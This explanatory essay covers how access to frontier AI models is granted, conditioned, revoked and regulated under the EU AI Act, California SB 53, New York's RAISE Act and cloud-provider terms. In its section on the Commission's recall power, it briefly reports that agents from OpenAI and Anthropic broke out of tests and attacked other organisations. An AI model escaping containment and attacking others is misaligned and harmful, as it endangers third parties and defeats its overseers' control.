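# Refusing and transferring access to frontier AI models

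## What it means to transfer access to an AI model, or to refuse

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Few organisations can afford to train one, so most users get access through the company that trained the model, a cloud provider, or a business that has built the model into a product. Transferring access means giving another party the ability to use, run, modify or own a model. A person who types questions into a chat window has limited access, while a company that obtains a complete copy of the model has nearly all of these abilities.

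Forms of access differ mainly in whether the user holds the model weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines these as the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. People can also use a model without holding its weights, which *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares to having a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

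Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft its discharge letters. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The hospital buys access through a cloud company, the host, which runs the developer's model on its own machines. The hospital is the deployer, because it uses the model in its own work. A regulator is any public authority that can permit, restrict or forbid the arrangement, such as a data-protection office, or a trade ministry if the model crosses a border. This purchase involves two transfers, from developer to host and from host to hospital, and someone can refuse either one. One organisation can also fill two roles, as when a developer runs its own model and sells access directly to the hospital.

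### From hosted use to ownership

With hosted use, the hospital sends text over a network and gets text back. If it buys access directly from the developer, the developer can monitor the traffic, cap requests, filter the answers, change the rules and close the account. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks six levels of access from fully closed to fully open. A provider can track users and enforce such limits because they reach the model over a network.

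A host between the developer and the customer changes this. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the customers' prompts nor the logs. The developer can still improve the model and supply a new version, and its contract may oblige the host to withdraw the old one, but the host controls which models run on its service.

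A further step is to let the recipient fine-tune the model, which means giving it extra training on the recipient's own examples. The hospital might supply a few thousand old letters so that the drafts come out in its house style. The altered version can stay on the developer's or host's machines, and Shevlane suggests that the developer vet each proposed change before it goes in. Access remains easy to revoke, and *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists withdrawing a single fine-tuned version among the measures open to a developer. But the developer knows less about how the altered model behaves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with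 harmful tasks). The developer's pre-release tests may therefore no longer describe the model the hospital uses.

The hospital may instead run the model itself, on machines that it rents. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-hosting. In managed hosting, another organisation takes responsibility for the machines. A developer can try to keep some control over a model that runs in a customer's cloud account by encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, or by issuing a licence key that expires. If these locks work, they give the developer a weak ability to revoke access, but no direct view of how the customer uses the model. Shevlane considers them less secure than keeping the model on the developer's side.

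Once someone holds an unlocked copy of the weights, the developer can publish a corrected version, but it reaches only those who choose to install it. If the copy is private, a contract can require the hospital to delete it on request, and O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to include such duties in their agreements with any partner that holds weights. These duties are hard to enforce. Solaiman calls restricted downloads an unreliable technical barrier because the releasing organisation cannot fully monitor whether recipients pass the files on. Licence terms are not much more reliable. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbade.

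Once a developer puts a model's weights on the internet for anyone to download, it has no way to recall every copy. Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can open a closed model at any later date but cannot close an open one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the risks spread across borders and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

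Holding a local copy also has advantages for the hospital. The model does not change unless the hospital changes it, nobody can cut off access, and patient records need not leave the building. An assessment is incomplete if it leaves out either the developer's loss of control or the hospital's security of supply. But a hospital that is allowed to hold a copy may not be able to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open-weight model, needed at least eight high-end Nvidia processors even at reduced numerical precision. The processors would cost about $200,000, not including servers. Many hospitals would take the free weights but still rent a host to run them. Because of the same expense, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from actors with money and expertise.

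Full ownership gives the buyer legal rights as well as a copy of the model. The new owner can license the model to others or refuse them access, and the seller keeps only the rights that the contract reserves for it. If the seller has also given up its own copy, it has nothing left to switch off. A hospital is unlikely to buy a frontier model on these terms, but another company or a government might.

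### How staged release and structured access arose

Developers argued about these choices well before models became as capable as they are now. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, but published only its smallest version, with 124 million parameters, for fear of fake news and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how larger versions followed in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, nine months after the first. This approach is called staged release, in which the developer publishes in steps and studies the effects of each before taking the next. Four research institutions also received early access to the larger models, under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. The delay allowed time for study but did not give OpenAI lasting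 control. Students at Brown University published a similar model, and OpenAI's team accepted that motivated outsiders could replicate whatever it withheld. In 2022 Stability AI began to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, and the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access opened.

Developers can instead offer structured access, which lets people use a model without receiving its weights. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in 2020, offering it only through a web page and a programming interface, and Shevlane named the practice and developed a theory of it. He argues that it needs both use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and modification controls, which stop users from removing the use controls. Publishing a model with a part missing does not achieve this. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT released it without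 the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate any text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the complete chatbot.

### Refusing, attaching conditions and revoking

A refusal happens before any access is transferred. The hospital asks for access, the developer or host declines, and the hospital keeps working as it did before. Every form of transfer can be refused, from a chat account to a sale.

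A provider can transfer access subject to conditions. Bedrock does this with Claude Fable 5, a model made by the American developer Anthropic. AWS's *Data retention* explains that customers can use the model only after allowing AWS to keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and to have people review them. A customer whose settings forbid this gets an error message instead of an answer. AWS does the reviewing, and Anthropic does not receive the content. For a hospital under strict confidentiality rules, such a condition may amount to a refusal.

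Revocation withdraws some or all of the access a recipient already has. O'Brien and colleagues describe options ranging from blocking a single user to shutting the model down completely, with hourly limits, removal of particular functions and bans on high-stakes uses in between. Revocation is more disruptive once people depend on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before people had come to rely much on either. If our hospital had spent a year rebuilding its discharge process around the model, a sudden shutdown would leave wards without discharge letters. In some industries, O'Brien and colleagues warn, an interruption could kill people. They recommend fallback systems, contracts that reserve the right to withdraw access, and a list, prepared in advance, of safety-critical customers who may keep access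 when others lose it.

Revoking access therefore causes problems that refusing it does not, and it is hardly possible once someone has an unlocked copy. This makes the decision to release especially important. A developer that hosts its model can let a doubtful customer use it, watch what happens, and cut off access if necessary. Publishing the weights removes that option, and Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer about to do so should treat lower levels of dangerous capability as grounds for holding back.

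### The discretionary override

Often the terms of access alone determine the outcome, and the hospital gets the model once it passes the checks and accepts the conditions. A discretionary override is a power to refuse, suspend or narrow a transfer based on a judgement about the individual case, even if the ordinary conditions are met. The developer might learn that criminals have been using the hospital's account and suspend it, even though the hospital has kept every term of its contract.

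Such powers differ a good deal in who holds them, what triggers them, what they cover, and who reviews them.

The holder may be the developer, the host, the deployer or a government. Under structured access it is usually the developer, and an obvious objection is that this concentrates power in a few companies with commercial interests. Shevlane's first reply is that open release lets each user use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it, so it does not really distribute the power in question. His second is that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) takes up the second idea and proposes that regulators, instead of developers, administer the tiers of access. The first reply seems weaker to me, because a user with a local copy is no longer subject to the developer's veto, which has some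 value for the hospital.

The trigger is the fact or finding that must exist before the holder may act. Somebody can check a trigger such as "We have logs of this account generating malware", whereas "We have concerns" barely counts as a trigger.

A decision's reach is the range of users, functions, models and places it affects, and this can be wider in practice than its wording suggests. The US order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 named only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for all customers to comply, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts.

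Review means that someone other than the holder can examine the decision and undo it. RUSI, a British defence think tank, has challenged AI companies' self-devised access tiers on this point, asking what recourse those left out have. Lack of review can distort behaviour even if the holder never uses the power. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, noted that outside auditors with early access to a model might be seen as risking that access if they published unflattering results, and proposed that a neutral board decide who gets access.

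### What a fixed rule does better, and worse

Under a fixed rule, a given fact always produces a given result, and nobody exercises discretion. The Bedrock retention check, for example, tests only whether the customer's setting meets the model's requirement. Such rules are fast, treat similar customers the same way, and let the hospital find out beforehand how the rule will apply to it. They are also easy to review, because a reviewer only has to establish whether the fact existed. However, they handle unforeseen cases badly, and a false alarm can cut off an innocent user.

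An override can deal with unforeseen cases, but it can also be slow, partial, or distorted by commercial interests. The danger that a developer will use it too rarely looks at least as serious as the danger people tend to worry about, that it will be used too often. A company that withdraws a model loses revenue and annoys its customers, who may move to a less careful competitor, so it has a strong incentive to wait for more evidence. Committing to a rule in advance reduces the temptation to delay.

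In practice, providers mix mechanical checks with discretion. OpenAI's early terms for GPT-3 sorted uses into those it generally allowed, those it banned, and a middle group that it judged case by case. AWS's check for data retention is mechanical, but AWS will consider exempting a customer, account by account and model by model. For Claude models, Anthropic decides who is eligible for an exemption.

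O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers where failure is rapid, and human ones where the thresholds may miss something or the decision needs careful thought. In one of their invented scenarios, a model starts returning answers unrelated to customers' questions. Once more than 3% of responses are unsatisfactory, an automatic limit suspends access for all but a small group of essential users. Staff spend the night examining the responses those users still receive, and suspect a hack. By five in the morning the chief executive is asleep, so the leader of the security team shuts the model down without waiting for permission, as the leader's written instructions allow.

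## Who is legally responsible after a model changes hands

Written instructions like these settle who may act inside one company. When a model passes from its developer to a host and then to a hospital, each may assume that another is monitoring it, and the law has to settle which duties each one has. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides these duties in the most detail. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to the largest models and contain little about transfers.

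"Responsible" here means having regulatory duties, such as documenting a model or reporting an accident. These laws create such duties, but they mostly do not determine who must compensate a patient harmed by a bad answer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the EU's executive interprets the AI Act, expressly leave liability law aside, so a company with no duties under the Act could still lose a lawsuit.

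### Who counts as the provider

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a finished tool that combines a model with an interface, instructions and other software. The provider of either one is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The provider of a frontier model is normally its developer. A software company that builds a letter-drafting tool on the model is the provider of the tool, and a hospital that uses the tool is its deployer.

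Nearly every kind of transfer counts as putting a model on the market. The Commission's examples include hosted access, a cloud service, a public download and a copy on the customer's own machines. A developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository remains responsible for it, because storing the files does not make the other company the provider. A company that commissions a model from another and then markets it is the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the Commission wants to look at each case.

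A developer can also avoid these duties by excluding the EU market. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to an American software company, which builds it into a product and sells it in France. The developer then becomes the model's provider in the EU, even if it has never dealt with a European customer. But if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the software company becomes the provider instead and takes on the duties, even though it did not train the model. The guidelines do not require anyone to approve the exclusion.

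The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so developers have good reason to follow them.

### What the developer must tell companies downstream

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as it stood in July 2026, lists four basic duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. One concerns copyright, one concerns a public summary of the training data, and two concern documentation for different audiences.

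The provider must keep a technical file on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. On request, it must give this file to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must also provide documents to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. These documents must give the companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. *Annex XII*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, starting with a general description of the model. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

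A downstream company has no automatic right to the full evaluation results, even though it may have to vouch for the finished product. The duty to share documents is owed only to providers of systems, so a hospital that builds its own drafting tool on the model can demand them, while a hospital that buys a finished tool depends on what the toolmaker passes on. Downstream providers that do not get what they need can complain through a reporting channel the AI Office has opened, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

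Developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which covers the most capable open models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission also does not count a licence as open-source if it bars commercial use or requires extra permission from companies with very many users.

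### When a recipient becomes the provider of a system

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are those for certain listed uses, such as hiring or emergency triage, and those that serve as safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways a distributor, deployer or other third party can take over as provider of a high-risk system. It can put its own name on one already on the market, though a contract may then allocate the duties differently. It can substantially modify one. Or it can change the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

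The last of these is the most likely to apply to our hospital. A tool that drafts discharge letters is probably not high-risk. But if the emergency department starts pasting in patients' notes and asking the tool who should be seen first, the hospital has changed the tool's purpose to triage. It then takes on a provider's duties, which include assessing the system's conformity with the Act, and the toolmaker is no longer the provider of that specific system. The model's developer keeps its own duties under Article 53, because Article 25 transfers responsibility only for the system.

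Without help, a hospital could hardly assess a system that someone else built, so the first provider must cooperate. Amendments of July 2026 specify that it must hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

The first provider owes the new provider none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This is a large exception, because the toolmaker can refuse a whole class of uses in advance with one sentence in its terms, without giving reasons or assessing any particular hospital. The hospital could still go ahead, but it would then be the provider of a high-risk system without the documents it needs to comply. The exception seems to cover only changes of purpose. A company that rebrands or modifies a system that was high-risk from the start is not changing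 it into a high-risk one, so the first provider would presumably still have to help.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or other component for it. The agreement must specify what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A developer that has put its weights on the internet would probably struggle to make an agreement with each company that downloads them. Standard licence terms might be enough, but Article 25 does not settle the point.

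The meaning of "substantial modification" is also unsettled for systems that keep changing after their release. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June 2026 that the AI Office was still writing guidelines on the term and on responsibilities along the supply chain. Companies have some time, because the July amendments postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for regulated products, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains.

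### The one-third rule for modified models

Article 25 covers systems, and the Act has no comparable rule for models. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, points out that the Act does not address who must comply after someone modifies a model. The Commission has issued guidelines to fill this gap. Under them, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original.

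If a model was trained with 3×10^25 operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 10^25. A company that fine-tunes the model with 2×10^24 operations, about 7% of the original amount, stays well below the threshold. A company that uses 1.2×10^25, or 40%, exceeds it and becomes a provider.

The Commission chose a relative limit because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. If a company retrains all of the parameters of an existing model, their number is the same on both sides and cancels out:

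compute for the modification ÷ compute for the original ≈ new examples ÷ original examples

Under this rule, a company therefore becomes the provider if it adds more than roughly a third as much data as the developer used. For a model trained on 12 trillion words, the threshold is about 4 trillion. A few thousand discharge letters contain perhaps a million words, so training a frontier model on them to match the hospital's house style will not make the hospital its provider.

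Developers do not always disclose how much compute they used. If the modifying company cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed limit applies instead. For a model with systemic risk this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10^23. In our example the fallback changes the result for a company in the middle:

| Operations added | Share of the original | Provider if the original figure is known (line at 10^25)? | Provider if it is unknown (line at 3.3×10^24)? |
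|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10^24 | 7% | No | No |
| 5×10^24 | 17% | No | Yes |
| 1.2×10^25 | 40% | Yes | Yes |

The gap between the proper threshold and the fallback widens as models grow. For an original model trained with 3×10^26 operations, the proper threshold would be 10^26, while the fallback would stay at 3.3×10^24, about thirty times lower. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave its customers with duties they would not otherwise have.

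For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version has it too. The company that added 1.2×10^25 operations must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the full duties of risk assessment, incident reporting and security.

Under the guidelines, control of the weights may also be important in deciding who modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's own service. Further training by the developer, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's life cycle and does not create a new model. In the Commission's view, that life cycle starts with the first large training run.

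Compute is arguably a poor measure of danger, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold by arguing that the developer cannot reasonably foresee larger changes, which implies that the developer should have foreseen smaller ones in its own risk assessment. This is fair to ask of a developer that hosts the model and can see what happens to it, but more demanding for one that has published the weights. The company that removed the safeguards, meanwhile, has no duties as the model's provider.

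In principle the Commission could still pursue such a company, because the underlying test is a significant change in systemic risk and the compute figure is only indicative. But the Commission's *General FAQ* states much more flatly that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed one third of the original compute, so a company that had relied on it would have a reasonable complaint. The rule may also miss gradual change. If two companies successively add 8×10^24 operations each to our example model, neither exceeds the threshold, although together they have added more than half of the original compute.

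The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the test, which it calls primarily forward-looking. So for now, a modified frontier model nearly always has either the original developer as its provider or no provider.

### When a deployer must stop using a system

A hospital that uses a high-risk system as intended, under the toolmaker's name, remains a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system according to the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the supervising authority without undue delay.

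This is a low threshold. Nobody has to have been harmed, and the hospital does not have to prove that the system is faulty. It would probably be enough for a nurse to notice that the triage tool keeps ranking chest pain in women as less urgent. After a serious incident, the hospital must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The duty resembles a discretionary override because it depends on the hospital's own judgement of the case, but it covers only the hospital's own use. The toolmaker can keep supplying other hospitals until it or an authority acts on the warning. Article 26 does not specify who decides when the hospital may resume use, which could matter to a department that has given up its old triage procedure. The duty does not cover the discharge letters, because a tool that only drafts letters is unlikely to be high-risk. Some people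 would give deployers a much wider say, including over models outside high-risk systems.

However, deployers work with limited knowledge. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) sorts the provisions of the AI Act and two other frameworks by the stage of a model's life at which they apply. Duties to produce evidence, such as logging and reporting, apply mostly around distribution and use. Training data and limits on the model's abilities are chosen earlier, where regulators see least. The sorting rests on the researchers' judgement rather than on measurement, but it fits our hospital well enough, since the hospital must keep records of behaviour that other people determined.

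Article 26 does not yet bind anyone. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, shows that the postponement covers the whole part of the Act that contains Articles 25 and 26. A hospital that uses AI for triage will have to comply from 2 December 2027.

### The Commission's power to have a model recalled

The European Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 93*, it may ask a provider to comply with its documentation duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

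The conditions for requesting a recall are surprisingly loose. Before the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk, it must have evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk at EU level. The next item in the list, which covers restriction, withdrawal and recall, has no such condition. It is subject only to the article's opening words, which require the request to be "necessary and appropriate". The text therefore does not require the same evidence for a recall, although one could argue that the strictest measure must need at least as much evidence as the milder one, and the general principle of proportionality in EU law supports this. A provider that disagreed with the Commission would have to go to the EU's courts.

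The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests any action. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that address that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. I expect most disputes to end with such commitments, since a recall would also affect every company that has built on the model.

The Commission did not use Article 93 in its first months of enforcement. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of questions, on safety and security, reportedly went to the developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries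 of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can itself evaluate the model.

The summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and attacked other organisations, increased the pressure. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Article 93, however, does not limit these measures to extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

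By December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The case would test how early the Act applies. The Act exempts some research, and the attacks happened during testing, but Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the attacks as a failure to assess risk. The Commission's view that a model's life cycle begins with its first large training run would support applying the Act during testing.

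### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million have the heaviest duties, and must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must notify the state of critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 has no provision like Article 93 of the EU AI Act that would let an official recall a model.

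The model in our worked example, at 3×10^25 operations, is too small for SB 53. Suppose instead that the original model took 3×10^26 operations to train. A company that adds 1.2×10^26 crosses the European one-third line and also exceeds California's threshold with its own training alone. A company that adds 5×10^25 does neither. It most likely isn't a developer under SB 53, even if California's count for the modified model includes the original training run and so reaches 3.5×10^26, because the definition of a developer also depends on the computing power that the company itself used.

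SB 53 has no rule on what happens when a developer sells its model. The seller remains a frontier developer because it trained a frontier model, even if it has handed over every copy. Buying the model does not make the buyer a frontier developer, because it has not trained one. If the buyer then releases the model to the public, nobody seems to have a duty to publish a report, because the buyer is not a frontier developer and the seller is not releasing the model.

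New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to large developers that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself, the recipient would count as the large developer and take over the duties.

It is unclear whether the amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps this clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's. If the amendments adopted California's definition of a developer without adding to it, a sale leaves the same gap in both states. If they kept the clause, New York's law is the only one of the three with an express rule for the outright sale of a model. A company buying a model should check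 the definitions in the amended act before signing to see whether it would also take on the seller's duties.

### Copied weights and divided rights

Suppose an employee of a host copies a released model's weights and posts them online, and a start-up uses them to sell a chat service. Under the AI Act, the original developer is still the provider of the model it put on the market, and the start-up is the provider of its own chat system. Unless the start-up has added a third of the original compute, it probably does not become the provider of the model, even if it renames the model, since the Act's rule on rebranding covers only high-risk systems. The Commission could ask the developer to recall the model, but the developer cannot delete a stranger's copy, and Article 93 gives the Commission no power over people who are not providers.

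Legal responsibility is even less clear if the weights leak before release. The developer has not yet put the model on the market, and the start-up did not develop it, so neither easily fits the definition of a provider. The developer of a model with systemic risk must protect it against theft. The Commission can therefore act against the developer for poor security, but that does not address the leaked copy.

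Under California's SB 53, the start-up is not a frontier developer because it did not train a model. The theft itself is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose weights are stolen might have no duty to report it. The June 2025 text of RAISE was broader. It required developers to report the theft or accidental release of weights within 72 hours if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, though later amendments may have narrowed this.

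A developer might also sell the commercial rights in a model to a second company but keep a copy for research. In California, the seller would remain the only frontier developer, even though the buyer would decide who gets access. The EU's guidelines cover companies that commission a model, form a consortium or modify someone else's work, but give no example of two companies that each hold part of the rights in a finished model. The seller would presumably remain the provider if it had already put the model on the European market.

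New York's clause, if it survives, would not help here, because it applies only when the seller keeps no rights at all. A seller could shed its duties only by giving up even the right to study its own model. A buyer could avoid taking on those duties by letting the seller keep some right of no commercial value, and the duties would then stay with a company that no longer controlled the model.

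## Cloud companies that run another developer's model

Rights in a model and control over it also separate when a cloud company sells access to a model that another company developed. Businesses can buy access to frontier models through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, or Foundry, the model catalogue on Microsoft's Azure. The developer keeps most of the legal duties for the model itself. Contracts settle everyday matters, such as who checks the customer, who reads the logs and who can cut off a customer's access, and the terms differ even between two models on the same cloud.

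### Claude on Amazon Bedrock

Suppose the hospital wants to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through Bedrock. AWS runs its own copy of the model, which Anthropic cannot access, and AWS's service terms forbid the hospital from extracting the weights. If the hospital fine-tunes a model, only the hospital may use the resulting version, and the developer cannot access that version either.

AWS holds the copy, but its *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of Claude and AWS as the seller of the openly licensed Qwen models that Alibaba developed. AWS invoices the hospital for Claude, and the hospital accepts both companies' terms. It therefore has contracts with both, and either can end its access.

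Anthropic's August 2025 terms for Bedrock require the hospital to answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who it is and how it uses the service. Anthropic may suspend the hospital if it reasonably believes that the hospital is breaking the usage policy, that somebody is attacking the service, or that the law forbids the supply. It may also suspend the hospital if the cost of supplying it increases materially. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes, and it can end the contract without any reason on 30 days' notice. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may also suspend a customer from a single model or from all of Bedrock for breaking the applicable terms or for not responding to its enquiries.

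AWS is much better placed than Anthropic to act, even though their powers look similar on paper. Anthropic doesn't have the prompts, so its reasonable belief would have to come from whatever usage information AWS decides to share, from the hospital's own answers or from an outside tip. Because AWS runs the service, Anthropic would presumably also have to ask AWS to block the account.

### Who reads the prompts

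AWS has changed its monitoring as the models have become more capable. In an older version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS promised that no human would read customers' prompts. Programs called classifiers did all the checking by labeling text as harmful or harmless, and AWS might share their statistics with developers.

AWS later required customers of Anthropic's most capable models to let it send their content to Anthropic for abuse detection, but only briefly. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared AWS's terms of 20 August and 1 September 2026 and found that AWS had deleted the clause. When Claude Fable 5.1 arrived that week, AWS (2026) announced that Amazon's own personnel would do the human review.

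How much traffic AWS stores depends on the model. It stores all Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, as it does for Fable 5. AWS staff may read the Fable 5.1 traffic that classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only flagged traffic, for automated checks. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, it stores nothing, whatever setting the customer chooses.

Anthropic's own documents do not quite match this arrangement. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models the company considers risky enough for extra rules, up to Fable 5.2 of November 2026, and applies those rules on every cloud. Under an archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers agree that Anthropic may keep and review what they send to such a model, even through a cloud company. If that clause still applies, the hospital has given Anthropic this permission, but Anthropic cannot use it on Bedrock because AWS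 no longer passes the content on.

Anthropic wants to retain data because some misuse can be detected only by comparing requests across time and accounts, as its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains. Many customers in regulated industries found this retention hard to accept, so in autumn 2026 Anthropic began letting customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. When the automated systems flag something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

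This would work well if a hospital employee were misusing the model, because the hospital could investigate without showing patient records to outsiders. It works badly if the customer itself is responsible for the misuse, because the customer receives the alert. Until the end of December 2026, eligible customers may also use Fable on Bedrock with no data retention. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check their traffic, but nobody can review it later for patterns of misuse.

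### Azure, Foundry and Google Cloud

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure much as AWS runs Claude on Bedrock. Microsoft's *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* (2025) rules out any access for the developers of models that Azure hosts, "including close partners like OpenAI". According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* (2024), Microsoft employees check what the monitoring system flags and can open nothing else. Some larger customers can apply to have the monitoring modified.

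Anthropic itself operates Claude in Microsoft Foundry and processes the customer's data, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. The customer chooses whether the service runs on Azure's machines or Anthropic's, but the full catalogue of Claude models is available only on Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. The charge appears on the customer's Azure bill, but Anthropic remains the seller, as Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports. Since June 2026, Microsoft has applied its own code of conduct to every model that customers deploy through Foundry, including other companies' models, according to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert.

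Google's arrangement for Claude resembles Amazon's. Google hosts and manages Claude on its Vertex AI platform, and customers also accept terms with Anthropic (Anthropic, 2024). In mid-2025, Google Cloud's monitoring rules let authorised employees examine flagged prompts, which Google stored for up to 30 days. Google could suspend customers who did not correct the problem, or whose abuse was severe or repeated.

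| | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI's models on Azure | Claude in Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the running copy of the weights? | AWS | Microsoft | Anthropic operates it, on Azure's machines or its own |
| Who vets customers? | AWS for the account; Anthropic may verify identity and use | Microsoft | Microsoft for the Azure account; Anthropic as seller |
| Who monitors misuse? | AWS | Microsoft | Anthropic |
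| Who sees the logs? | AWS | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Who may suspend a customer? | AWS or Anthropic | Microsoft | Anthropic; probably also Microsoft, under its code of conduct |
| Who is liable to the customer? | Anthropic for the model, within limits; AWS for its platform | Microsoft, as seller | Anthropic, as seller |

The entries on vetting and suspension in the two Microsoft columns are partly inferred from who sells and operates the service. The same model can also fall under different columns. When a customer uses Claude inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, Anthropic is only a subcontractor, and Microsoft's terms apply, including its promise to defend customers against copyright claims. A customer that wants more control can have Microsoft put the weights of some models on dedicated virtual machines that the customer manages.

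### What the customer can recover

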